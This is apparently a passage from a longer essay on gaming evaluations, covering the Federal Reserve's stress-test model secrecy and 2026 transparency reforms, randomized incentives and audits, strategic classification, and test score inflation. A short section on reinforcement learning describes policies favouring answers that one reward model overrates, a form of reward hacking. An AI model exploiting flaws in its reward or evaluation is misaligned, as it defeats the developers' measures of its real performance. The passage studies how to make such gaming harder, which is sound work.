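Every year the Federal Reserve writes a *scenario*, an imaginary recession described by 28 variables such as unemployment and house prices. Its 21 component models combine the scenario with data on each bank's business and project the bank's capital over nine quarters. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the bank must then hold a *stress capital buffer* on top of its minimum capital requirement. The buffer equals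 the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio from the start to the lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends.

For example, suppose a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets starts with a capital ratio of 12%, the models project a low of 9.2%, and it plans dividends of 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.3%, or $33 billion. If it can rearrange its loans so that the models project a low of 9.7%, the buffer falls by $5 billion, whether or not the new loans are safer.

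The Federal Reserve announced the stress test scenario by 15 February each year. Knowing the scenario did little to help banks prepare, because the test used their portfolios as of 31 December, before the announcement. Knowing the models would have been more useful to a bank planning ahead, but the Federal Reserve described them only broadly until 2019. It then published some equations, a list of key variables and the models' results for hypothetical loan portfolios, but not the full models.

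Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, defended this secrecy in 2016. "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system", he said in a speech quoted in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020). He expected that banks would then fit their portfolios to the model's parameters and take risks that the test captured badly. Suppose the model projects losses of 4% on two kinds of loan, but a bank's own records suggest 2% on one and 7% on the other, which pays more interest. A bank that knows the formula can move its money into the riskier loans and earn more, with no increase in its capital buffer.

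### When secrecy helps and when it hurts

Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse a simple version of the problem. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and it knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator's model gives only a noisy estimate of that value, the score. The bank prefers the risky asset whatever its value, but society benefits only if the value is high enough. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. A bank with the risky asset passes if the score reaches a pass mark. Otherwise, it must give up the asset and bear a cost for failing.

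If the regulator reveals the score in advance, a bank that is going to pass buys the risky asset even if it knows the asset is bad. The bank's own knowledge, which is better than the regulator's, then has no effect on the decision.

If the regulator keeps the score secret, the bank has to weigh the gain from passing against the loss from failing. Better assets are more likely to pass, so the bank uses what it knows about them and buys only those above a certain value. But a bank that is very afraid of failing will also turn down assets that society would want it to hold.

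Suppose the asset's value in a crisis is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and society gains that value minus 0.5. A bank that buys the asset gains 1 if it passes the test and loses c if it fails, so it buys if its chance of passing is at least c/(1 + c). The score also runs from 0 to 1. With a pass mark of 0.5, the worst asset passes 25% of the time and the best 75%. With a pass mark of 0.25, these chances are 56% and 94%. The last column of the table compares society's gain with what it would get if the bank bought exactly the assets worth more than 0.5.

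| Cost of failing (c) | What the regulator does | When the bank buys | Share of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Reveals the score, pass mark 0.5 | Whenever the score passes | 33% |
| 1 | Keeps the score secret, pass mark 0.5 | If the value is at least 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | Keeps the score secret, pass mark 0.5 | Never | 0% |
| 3 | Keeps the score secret, pass mark 0.25 | If the value is at least 0.5 | 88% |
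| 0.2 | Keeps the score secret, pass mark 0.68 | If the value is at least 0.15 | 36% |
| 0.2 | Reveals only whether the score is above 0.6, pass mark 0.5 | Always if it is above; otherwise if the value is at least 0.5 | 43% |

With a pass mark of 0.5, secrecy is much better than disclosure for a bank with c = 1 and much worse for a bank with c = 3. An easier test fixes this for the second bank. Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, the best secret test always beats the best fully disclosed one if the regulator can choose the pass mark freely.

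The last two rows show why some disclosure can be better still. A bank that hardly minds failing is cautious only if the test is very hard, which also rejects many good assets. If the regulator reveals only whether the score is above 0.6, a bank told "above" knows it will pass and buys anything, as it would under full disclosure. A bank told "below" will probably fail, so it buys only if it knows the asset is good. The regulator can then use a lower pass mark and reject fewer good assets.

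These results depend on the bank knowing more about its assets than the regulator does, and on the regulator committing to its rules in advance, even when they require failing a bank whose asset looks worth keeping. Without that commitment, partial disclosure may not be possible, leaving the regulator to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing.

The most doubtful condition is that the regulator can tailor the pass mark to each bank, since in practice it usually has to apply one standard to all of them. Suppose that in the example four banks in five lose only 0.2 by failing and the fifth loses 20. A single secret pass mark then achieves at most about 29% of the best outcome, compared with 33% under disclosure. Leitner and Williams show that full transparency beats secrecy whenever banks differ enough.

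Publishing the models doesn't necessarily mean raising capital requirements, either. In the example, the best pass mark under disclosure is 0.5, which is harder than the secret test for the bank with c = 3 and easier for the bank with c = 0.2. Nobody knows c for real banks, so the theory explains what the choice depends on, but we can't use it to tell which policy was right for the Federal Reserve.

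### What banks do in practice

Most of the evidence on how banks respond is indirect. Leitner and Williams cite studies showing that stress tests affect how much banks lend and how they divide their lending between safe and risky loans, but these studies don't establish whether the change was good for society or whether secrecy contributed to it. They also cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggesting that uncertainty about new mortgage rules caused banks to lend less. This fits the idea that secrecy discourages useful lending, although those rules were not about stress tests.

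The banks in the test have more than doubled their common equity ratios since 2009 and added over $1 trillion in common equity, according to the Federal Reserve. Other capital requirements also became stricter in those years, so the increase is only weak evidence of the test's effect, and it doesn't show whether keeping the models secret helped.

In the European Union's stress tests, banks project their losses with their own models, under a common scenario and method, and supervisors then challenge the results. A bank can therefore game the test by changing its model to lower its projected losses, without changing its loans. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. It found that model changes reduced losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario if their models had stayed the same. Ordinary improvements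 in modelling would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by running its own models, and one of its principles is that its projections should be independent of the banks' own. The Fed still controls the models after publishing them, but the banks can use the published formula to choose their portfolios. Tarullo expected this kind of gaming, and nobody has yet had time to measure how much of it occurs.

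### How the Federal Reserve changed its policy

Banks had complained for years that stress test results were unpredictable and that even careful preparation could end in a costly failure. In 2024, several of their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would make the test more transparent, and published its proposal in October 2025. Hintze (2026), writing for the risk managers' association GARP, says the lawsuit prompted the reform.

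The proposal included documentation of every model's equations, variables and coefficients, its limitations, and the reasons for choosing it over alternatives. The Federal Reserve would publish this documentation every year and ask for comments before making a material change to a model, meaning one that would move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move the banks' ratios by at least 0.1 points on average. The public would also comment on each year's scenario, starting in mid-October. The proposal therefore moved the date of the portfolio snapshot from 31 December to 30 September, so that banks would still see the scenario only after the snapshot.

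In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) issued the final scenarios for that year's test, which were much like the draft. It also voted to leave each bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new buffers with models that took account of the comments. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said waiting would let the Federal Reserve correct any deficiencies in the models first.

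Governor Michael Barr voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), he argues that taking comments on the models makes the tests stagnate, and that the freeze was already an example because it held buffers "at outdated levels". But the freeze did not obviously favour the banks. Updated buffers would probably have been lower on average, since the banks' total capital fell less in June's test than in any year since 2020 (Campbell 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

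The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, gives the count), with Barr again opposed. The details come from the Brazilian news site TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste de estresse*. The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, with two features that bear on gaming and on speed:

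- Banks with large trading businesses will face two imaginary market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This works like taking the lowest of several reward models' scores, because a trading portfolio that happens to suit one shock gains nothing if it does badly under the other.
- From 2028, the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half. Averaging alone would do that if the results were independent from year to year, since each year's change would then be half the difference between two results. It also means that a new risk has only half its effect on the buffer in the first year that the test detects it.

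The trade groups told the Ohio federal court on 3 December 2026 that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). According to *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, they said they did so because the Federal Reserve now discloses the models before the test, asks banks for their opinions and averages the results.

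### The arguments on each side

Bowman's main argument is about due process. A bank's stress capital buffer is a legal requirement, and she thinks such requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (RegReport, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency*, 2025). She also objected to the year-to-year swings in results and the lack of a meaningful appeals process (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*).

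Under the Federal Reserve's proposal, academics, analysts and banks could find mistakes in the models. A bank could work out in advance how much capital a new line of business would require. Investors could judge a bank's risks better if they understood what its stress test result means.

Barr thinks the reforms produce a test that lacks credibility and can no longer assess the largest banks effectively. Credibility matters because the first stress test, in 2009, was meant to restore confidence in the banking system during a financial crisis. In a September 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), Barr recalled that restoring confidence required credible information from a reliable source and a government promise to support the banks.

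Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the plan to average results. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide", she said, as quoted by Banking Dive. Her objection mixes certainty about the buffer with certainty about the formula. A bank that knows its buffer will change slowly can still be wrong about its losses in a recession. Knowing the exact formula is more harmful, because the bank can then look for risks that the formula misses.

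Federal Reserve staff acknowledged costs when they recommended the change. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress testing framework*, warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks rely on the same models as the regulator. They also warned that public comment could delay important changes while risks build up in areas where the test is too lenient.

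Both problems make errors more alike, and similar errors also weaken an ensemble. If every bank uses the Federal Reserve's model to judge its own risks, nobody has an independent estimate that could show where the model is wrong. If the model underestimates the risk of one kind of loan, many banks could buy more of those loans at the same time. Leitner and Williams point out that even publishing results for hypothetical portfolios could make banks' holdings more alike.

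The delay is more serious because banks are likely to comment, and they gain by pointing out that a model overstates their losses but have no reason to point out that it understates them. When the trade groups explained why they were dropping the suit, they also suggested changes to how the models treat income such as credit-card rewards, investment banking and wealth management. These suggestions may well be correct, but if most comments come from banks, corrections will tend to lower projected losses. Academics and analysts could balance this if enough of them study the 21 models.

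Barr would prefer to separate the stress test from capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. The test would then be a measure that supervisors watch, and banks would have much less reason to game it. But it would also put less pressure on a weak bank to raise capital. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the trade groups that sued, replied that Barr's approach would be bad policy, abandon the move towards transparency and be inconsistent with the law.

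### A formula that is still secret

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has kept its equivalent secret. It scores individual tax returns with a statistical formula called the *discriminant function*, and a high score means that an audit is likely to change the amount of tax owed. Staff review high-scoring returns and decide which to audit. Federal law allows the IRS to withhold the formula if publishing it would seriously impair enforcement. The reasoning is the same as Tarullo's. If taxpayers knew how much weight the formula gave each deduction, they could keep their false claims just below the level that attracts attention.

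Secrecy is easier to defend for audit selection than for stress tests, because the score only decides whom the IRS examines, not what anyone owes. An auditor still has to find a mistake in the return, and the taxpayer can dispute the finding in court under published tax law. A bank's buffer, by contrast, came straight from the secret models, so a bank that thought the result was wrong could not show which step was at fault. This was the banks' strongest legal objection. They have dropped their case, so the Ohio court won't decide whether the old system was lawful.

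Secret audit selection can still be unfair. If the formula scores some group of honest taxpayers too high, they will face more audits, which take time and money even if they find nothing. An individual can't detect this from a single audit, and outside researchers can't inspect the formula. The IRS can check, because it also audits randomly chosen returns, which show how often people with low scores owe more tax. The public has to trust that the IRS does this and acts on what it finds.

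A secret rule stays secret longer when each result reveals less about it. A taxpayer learns at most whether the IRS chose her return, and most people are never audited, so she can infer almost nothing about the weights the IRS uses to score returns. A firm that prepares many thousands of returns could learn more by comparing those that led to audits with those that didn't. Banks learned far more from stress tests. Each June, the Federal Reserve published every bank's projected losses, revenues and capital, and the scenario was already public. With several years of results from some 30 banks, a consultant could estimate roughly how the models treated different kinds of loan, although the Federal Reserve updated its models every year, which made older results less useful. The largest banks, whose failure would do the most harm, probably learned the most because they had the staff and data to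 do this analysis.

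## Randomizing what is measured

A designer who publishes her measures can still keep people uncertain by randomizing part of the evaluation. She can use *random weights*, so that everyone knows the measures but not how much each one will count; *random selection* of the topics an exam covers or the sites an inspector visits; or *random assignment* of who checks whom.

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every subject equally if they could not know what the exam would cover. In 2004 Bevan and Hood, who documented the gaming of English hospital targets, called for "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite both and ask when such unpredictability works.

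### When random weights change nothing

Suppose an engineer has 10 hours a week to divide between repairing faults and writing manuals. She is slightly better at repairs, so an hour earns her 1.2 points on the repair measure or 1 point on the manual measure. Her employer can pay $10 a point on both measures, or he can toss a coin after the work is done to choose one measure and pay $20 a point on that one alone.

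| How she spends the week | Pay with fixed weights | Pay with the coin toss | Average pay with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on repairs | $120 | $240 or $0 | $120 |
| Half on each | $110 | $120 or $100 | $110 |
| All on manuals | $100 | $0 or $200 | $100 |

Her average pay is the same under both schemes, whatever she does. A *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about average pay, will therefore spend the whole week on repairs either way. Randomizing the weights makes no difference to such a person whenever pay is proportional to the scores, because the average of the random weights then works like a fixed weight.

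A *risk-averse* person will give up some average pay for more certainty. She may well split her time and accept about $110 rather than gamble on getting either $240 or nothing. The coin toss can also change a risk-neutral engineer's behaviour if a bad result would hurt her much more than the lost points. If the employer dismisses anyone who scores zero on the measure that counts, she has a 50% chance of losing her job if she spends the week only on repairs.

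Reinforcement learning is normally risk-neutral, like the engineer, because it raises the policy's average reward. Suppose a developer has five reward models and scores each answer with one of them, drawn at random. An answer's expected reward is then the mean of the five scores, so on average training pushes the policy in the same direction as training on the mean would. Answer B in the earlier table, which one model greatly overrated, would still beat answer A in expected reward.

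Drawing one model at random to score each answer saves computation but makes the rewards noisier. B's reward would vary with a standard deviation of 1.8. To make the optimizer avoid answers like B, the developer has to penalize disagreement between models. Calculating that penalty requires scoring each answer with several models, which uses up most of the computation saved.

Best-of-n sampling works differently because it keeps only the top answer. If the developer picks one model at random for each prompt to rank all the candidates, the results are on average the same as with a single model. She loses the benefit of averaging the models' scores, which was substantial in Coste's experiments.

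### A worker who knows which task is easier

Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks. One task takes more effort than the other, by a factor of q, and only the worker knows which. The employer wants both done in roughly equal amounts.

If she knew which task he found harder, she could pay q times as much for it, and he would be willing to do both. She doesn't know, and Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published, proportional pay schemes gets both types of worker to do some of each task. If she offers a choice of two schemes, each favouring a different task, a worker who finds the first task easier will choose the scheme that pays more for the first task, which she meant for the other type, and do only that task.

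Their alternative is a coin toss. One task will pay p per unit and the other kp, where k is less than 1, and the worker chooses his effort before the toss. If k is zero, the gap between his effort on the easier task and on the harder one is

ln(q)/(rp),

where r measures his risk aversion, provided r is large enough for him to do both tasks. The gap shrinks as he becomes more risk-averse, because balanced work insures him against the toss. The employer can shrink it further by making k negative, so that he loses money for output on the task that the toss goes against.

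Suppose the harder task takes 20% more effort. The table shows the share of the worker's effort that goes to the easier task, calculated from the paper's equations. The average rate is 0.5 per unit on each task in both columns.

| Risk aversion (r) | One task pays 1, the other 0 | One task pays 2, the other −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 55% |
| 1 | 71% | 52% |
| 4 | 55% | 51% |

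More extreme rates balance the work better, but they also make the worker's pay depend more on measurement error. If the errors on the two measures are independent, rates of 1 and 0 double the variance they add to his pay, compared with a fixed rate of 0.5 on each. Rates of 2 and −1 multiply it by ten. The employer has to pay him more to compensate for this risk and for the risk of the toss itself.

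Published weights are therefore better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker finds both equally easy, if he is not risk-averse enough for the coin toss to make him do both, or if the employer cares too little about balance. The coin toss does best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, when he is very risk-averse and the measures are precise, or when the errors in the two measures are small or strongly correlated. In the extremes of these last cases, the employer does almost as well as if she knew which task he prefers.

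These results are theoretical and assume that pay is proportional to the scores once the coin has been tossed. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published formula could beat the coin toss, but they argue that workers would struggle to understand it. Institutions may also be less risk-averse than individuals because a large hospital can absorb an unlucky year, though a manager who might lose her job over one is probably still risk-averse.

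The employer could also choose the scheme herself instead of relying on the toss. If she chooses after seeing the scores, she will tend to pick the cheaper scheme, which pays the higher rate for whatever the worker neglected. The worker anticipates this and balances his work even more, and Ederer and colleagues found that the employer does at least as well as with the toss. But this gives her the discretion that Manheim warned evaluators could abuse.

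### Checking a random part

A designer who can't check everything can check a randomly chosen part. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this problem in 2006, using school tests, speeding and terrorism as examples. According to Ederer and colleagues, he assumes that a test can cover only some of the topics and identifies conditions under which keeping the tested topics secret improves incentives.

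A simple example illustrates these conditions. Suppose a course has ten topics and the test covers two. Knowing a tested topic is worth 10 units of effort to a pupil. If the teacher announces the two topics, she learns them if each takes less than 10 units. If he draws them at random after she has studied, each topic has a 20% chance of appearing, so she learns a topic only if it takes less than 2.

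| Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned, announced test | Topics learned, random test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The random test is much better for pupils who learn easily, and the announced test is better for those who find learning harder but not prohibitively hard. In a class with only these two kinds of pupil, the random test produces more learning overall if more than a fifth learn easily. The same calculation applies to speeding. If patrols are few and fines are small, secret patrols may deter almost nobody, whereas announcing their locations at least slows traffic there.

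To a risk-neutral pupil, the random test is equivalent to a test of all ten topics with a reward of 2 for each. Random selection therefore gives pupils a weak incentive to learn every topic, while the teacher marks only a fifth of them. The teacher can strengthen the incentive by testing more topics or increasing the reward. If knowing a tested topic were worth 25, pupils who need an expected reward of at least 4 to learn a topic would also learn all ten.

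The stakes cannot always be raised, as a field experiment in Indonesia illustrates. Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a road with sand, rock and gravel, using government money. In randomly chosen subdistricts, 283 villages learned before construction began that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other 325 faced the usual audit probability of about 4%. Auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, but officials who had stolen money usually had to return it publicly.

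To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and calculated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost in honest construction. The difference between the cost a village reported and this independent estimate of the cost averaged about 24% of spending.

The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, and according to an abstract of the working paper *Monitoring Corruption*, this saved more than enough to make the audits cost-effective. But almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages. Olken suggests one reason is that auditors mostly found procedural faults, which could not prove a crime. Project officials who expected an audit also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, so they may have replaced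 one form of corruption with another.

The experiment made audits more likely, but the announcement also made them less of a surprise, so it doesn't test whether unpredictable audits work better than predictable ones with the same budget. Making an audit about 25 times as likely removed less than a third of the missing spending, so the penalties were probably too weak for rare random audits to deter much.

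### Choosing the checker at random

Random assignment addresses a different problem: people may choose or win over the person who checks them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit yearly audits, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit often cost less than taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, when 59% actually were.

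Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose half of 473 plants, stratified by region, and changed four things for them over two years:

- A draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
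- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

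Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate benefit. A regulator could also stop plants from choosing their auditors by other means, such as a fixed rotation. Random assignment is harder for plants to influence or anticipate, but nobody tested whether that mattered in Gujarat.

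Random assignment also makes lenient auditors easier to find. When plants choose their auditors, an auditor with unusually clean reports may have cleaner clients. Random assignment should give each auditor a similar mix of plants, so a large and lasting difference in average readings suggests that the difference comes from the auditors.

### Random rules for passing and failing

*Strategic classification* studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give someone a loan or a university place, when people can spend money or effort to change the information about themselves and pass. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that the most accurate rule sometimes has to be random.

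In one example, half the applicants have a high score and are qualified, and the other half have a low score and are not. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and a low scorer can raise her score for 0.5 without becoming better qualified. If the rule accepts only high scores, every low scorer raises hers, everyone passes, and the rule classifies only half of the applicants correctly. A rule that accepts nobody also classifies only half correctly.

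Now suppose the rule always accepts high scorers and accepts low scorers half the time. A low scorer who raises her score improves her chance of acceptance by 0.5, which exactly offsets the effort required, so she doesn't bother. The rule then classifies all the qualified applicants and half of the others correctly, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

This works even though the applicants are risk-neutral, whereas the engineer's coin toss would not work if she were risk-neutral. With a fixed pass mark, a tiny improvement in score near the mark brings an applicant a large gain, and the random rule makes that gain more gradual. The engineer's pay already rose in proportion to her score, so there was no jump to smooth.

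Where scores can go higher, a designer can instead raise the pass mark, but then some qualified people have to raise their scores too. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, scores run from 1 to 100, people with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point takes effort worth a third of the value of passing. A pass mark of 52 separates the two groups perfectly, because a person with 49 would need effort worth the full value of passing to reach it. But qualified people with 50 and 51 also have to gain extra points. A random rule could instead accept everyone above 50, two thirds of those with 50, a third of those with 49 and nobody below. This removes the need for extra effort but makes a few mistakes. If the scores are evenly spread, the mistakes do less harm than the wasted effort did. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general assumptions about the effort needed to change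 a score, some rule that gives nobody a reason to change their score is best when the designer counts both mistakes and the effort of qualified people.

The designer has an incentive to break the promise. Once the low scorers have left their scores alone, she can identify every one of them and would make no errors if she rejected them all. Applicants who expect this will raise their scores after all. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed one has this weakness. The problem is worse when many colleges select from the same applicants, because each college gains by dropping the lottery while the others keep it.

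They suggest adding noise to the scores as an alternative, for example by limiting what information the decision maker receives. She can't remove the noise later, because she never learns the exact scores. In some of their examples, a fixed rule with noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed rule with exact ones. Noise can also make the rule fairer between two equally qualified groups if changing a score is harder for one of them. With exact scores, a single pass mark was less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group found changing scores harder or easier. The right amount of noise made accuracy equal for both groups. These examples all use a single score, so they show that noise can help, but not how often it would in practice.

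### Luck and the law

In the example with the 75% accurate rule, two applicants with the same low score can get different results. Braverman and Garg note that this may be illegal where people with identical records must receive identical decisions. Podimata's (2025) review of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, calls this a policy dilemma, because the law may forbid the most accurate rule. The review also cites work showing that concealing a rule can reduce errors but can also increase them, because the designer can predict more precisely how people will respond to a published rule.

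Random weights raise a similar objection. If two engineers both spend the week on repairs, one could earn $240 and the other nothing. Tossing the coin every week would reduce the unfairness, since luck evens out over a year, but it would also remove most of the risk that made a risk-averse engineer balance her work. Over 52 independent tosses, the standard deviation of her average weekly pay falls from $120 to about $17, so she can go back to doing only repairs with little risk.

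Random checks are easier to defend because the draw, like the secret formula for tax audits, decides only who gets examined. People who break the rules can still escape by luck. Assigning checkers at random can also be unfair if some are stricter than others. If one inspector fails 30% of plants and another fails 10% of similar plants, a plant's result depends partly on the draw. A regulator can reduce this by comparing inspectors' averages and having a second inspector repeat some of the checks, as the agency did in Gujarat.

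## Replacing benchmarks and school tests as they wear out

Hiding or randomizing a test makes it harder to prepare for, but teachers and developers still learn which kinds of questions tend to appear, so it eventually needs replacing. High scores alone don't show when to replace it. A test is *worn out*, and needs different questions, if scores rise while the skill it is meant to measure does not. It is *saturated*, and needs harder questions, if the people or models taking it score near the maximum because they have acquired the skill.

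The education researcher Daniel Koretz uses a vocabulary test to illustrate how tests wear out, and Ofqual's *An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) repeats his example. Suppose a pupil knows 4,000 of 10,000 words. If a test asks about 50 of the 10,000, she will get about 20 right. If her teacher works out which words are on the test and teaches her the 30 she doesn't know, she will get full marks, but her vocabulary will have grown only to 4,030 words.

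A designer has three main ways to tell wear from saturation:

- She can give a fresh *parallel form*, which has new questions written to the same plan. Scores fall if pupils had memorized the old questions.
- She can *audit the items*, for example by comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question, or by checking whether the official answers are right.
- She can make a *low-stakes comparison* with another test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for.

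### A school district that changed its test

Schools have the longest record of tests wearing out. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district in the United States. The district used a commercial test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to a competitor, Test B. Both were ordinary multiple-choice tests. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

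The scores are in school years. An average American pupil seven months into third grade scores 3.7, and 0.1 is one month of school.

| Year and test | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C, last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987, Test B, first official year | 3.7 |
| 1990, Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990, Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

The district's own scores follow a *sawtooth* pattern, dropping when a new test arrives and then climbing as teachers and pupils get used to it. By 1990 they were back at their 1986 level, so parents could not have seen from them that pupils did four months worse on the old test than their predecessors had.

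Comparing the two tests in the same year avoids the problem that the pupils of 1990 may have known less maths, which could explain that fall. Test B's national averages were seven years newer than Test C's, and pupils had improved in between, so the researchers converted the Test C scores to newer averages. The median school then scored 3.7 on Test C, about six months lower than on Test B.

Pupils may not have tried hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave 136 pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after they took the official one. The median maths score was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official form, so low motivation probably explains little of the gap. However, practice on the official test may have hidden some of the effect of low motivation.

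This result also shows that a parallel form can completely miss the effect of teaching a particular kind of question. New questions of the same design gave the same high score, so teachers had probably taught that kind of question rather than the specific questions. The gap reappeared when the researchers wrote a test with the same content as Test B but with open-ended questions, which they calibrated in two other districts to allow for its greater difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower on it in maths and three months lower in reading.

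Reading scores did not follow the sawtooth pattern. They fell by eight months when Test B was introduced and had risen by only one month three years later. In 1990, pupils did about as well on Test C as on Test B.

These were early findings from one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon* takes its title from a 1980s report that nearly every US state claimed to be above the national average. It argues that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin and consists largely of this study, which names neither the district nor the tests. It also criticizes researchers who rule out deliberate cheating by educators as a cause. Cheating and coaching would both raise scores without raising skill, so the dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether the test is worn out.

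### Comparing state tests with a national one

Later studies have a much broader base and mostly compare state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that is given to samples of pupils and carries few consequences for schools. In Texas in the 1990s, minority pupils made large gains on the state test and much smaller ones on NAEP, according to a book by Koretz, as reported by Education Week (2008). *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests.

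New York had one of the larger gaps between gains on its state test and gains on NAEP. In the first three years of the state's eighth-grade maths test, the average score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period, according to *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016). State officials publicly called the results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

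Typical gaps are smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most thorough recent estimate, compared state and NAEP trends between 2009 and 2024. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. At that rate, the gap after ten years would be 0.25 standard deviations, enough to make an average pupil look as if she were at the 60th percentile. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the tests cover rather than from inflation.

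NAEP is also a noisy check on any one state, because it tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. Around half of the variation in its two-year changes is error. reardon and colleagues found that an estimate based on the state's own test, after statistical correction, could sometimes predict the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP result. An inflated measure can therefore stay useful if the state knows roughly how inflated it is. The state learns this by comparing its results with NAEP, so it still needs a second test.

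Researchers can find it harder to get permission to study a test than to get the data. Koretz told Education Week that officials often rebuffed such requests. In the 1991 study, one district withdrew only weeks before the testing because it feared the political risk of being identified.

### How long a new exam takes to settle

Scores on a new test usually start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, level off and then slowly decline, as Hoff (2000) reported. Koretz called this pattern "pretty much universal", although reading scores in his own study had not recovered.

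Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, measured how long pupils' marks keep rising after exam reforms. It studied *grade boundaries*, the lowest marks that earn each grade, in more than 1,500 exam units after reforms in 2010 and 2011. Examiners raise a boundary if pupils' marks improve for reasons other than ability, such as an easier paper. Boundaries rose quickly for three years and more slowly after that. In Ofqual's simulations, this was equivalent to about 2% more pupils reaching a grade each year for three years, then 0.5% more each year.

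Grade boundaries are an indirect measure of pupils' work, so Ofqual also asked examiners in four subjects to rank scripts from different years. Most of their rankings followed the same pattern. Ofqual concludes that improvements after the third year are more likely to be real. The slower rise after that could still include some wear, since teachers may keep finding small tricks for many years.

In England, awarding bodies adjust for the drop in scores by lowering the grade boundaries for a new exam, so that the first pupils to take it don't suffer from their teachers' inexperience. Newton's *What is the Sawtooth Effect?* recounts a suggestion that this went wrong with a new maths syllabus in 1986. The committee may have lowered the standard that year, then used it as the reference the next year, forgetting that it included a special allowance. Each later committee would then have copied the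 lower standard.

A similar uncertainty affects the GCSE, the exam that English pupils take at about 16. Between 1988, its first year, and 1994, the share of entries graded C or better in English rose from 44% to 58%. Newton's report questions much of this kind of rise, but no unchanging test existed to settle how much of it was learning.

### Audit items inside a live test

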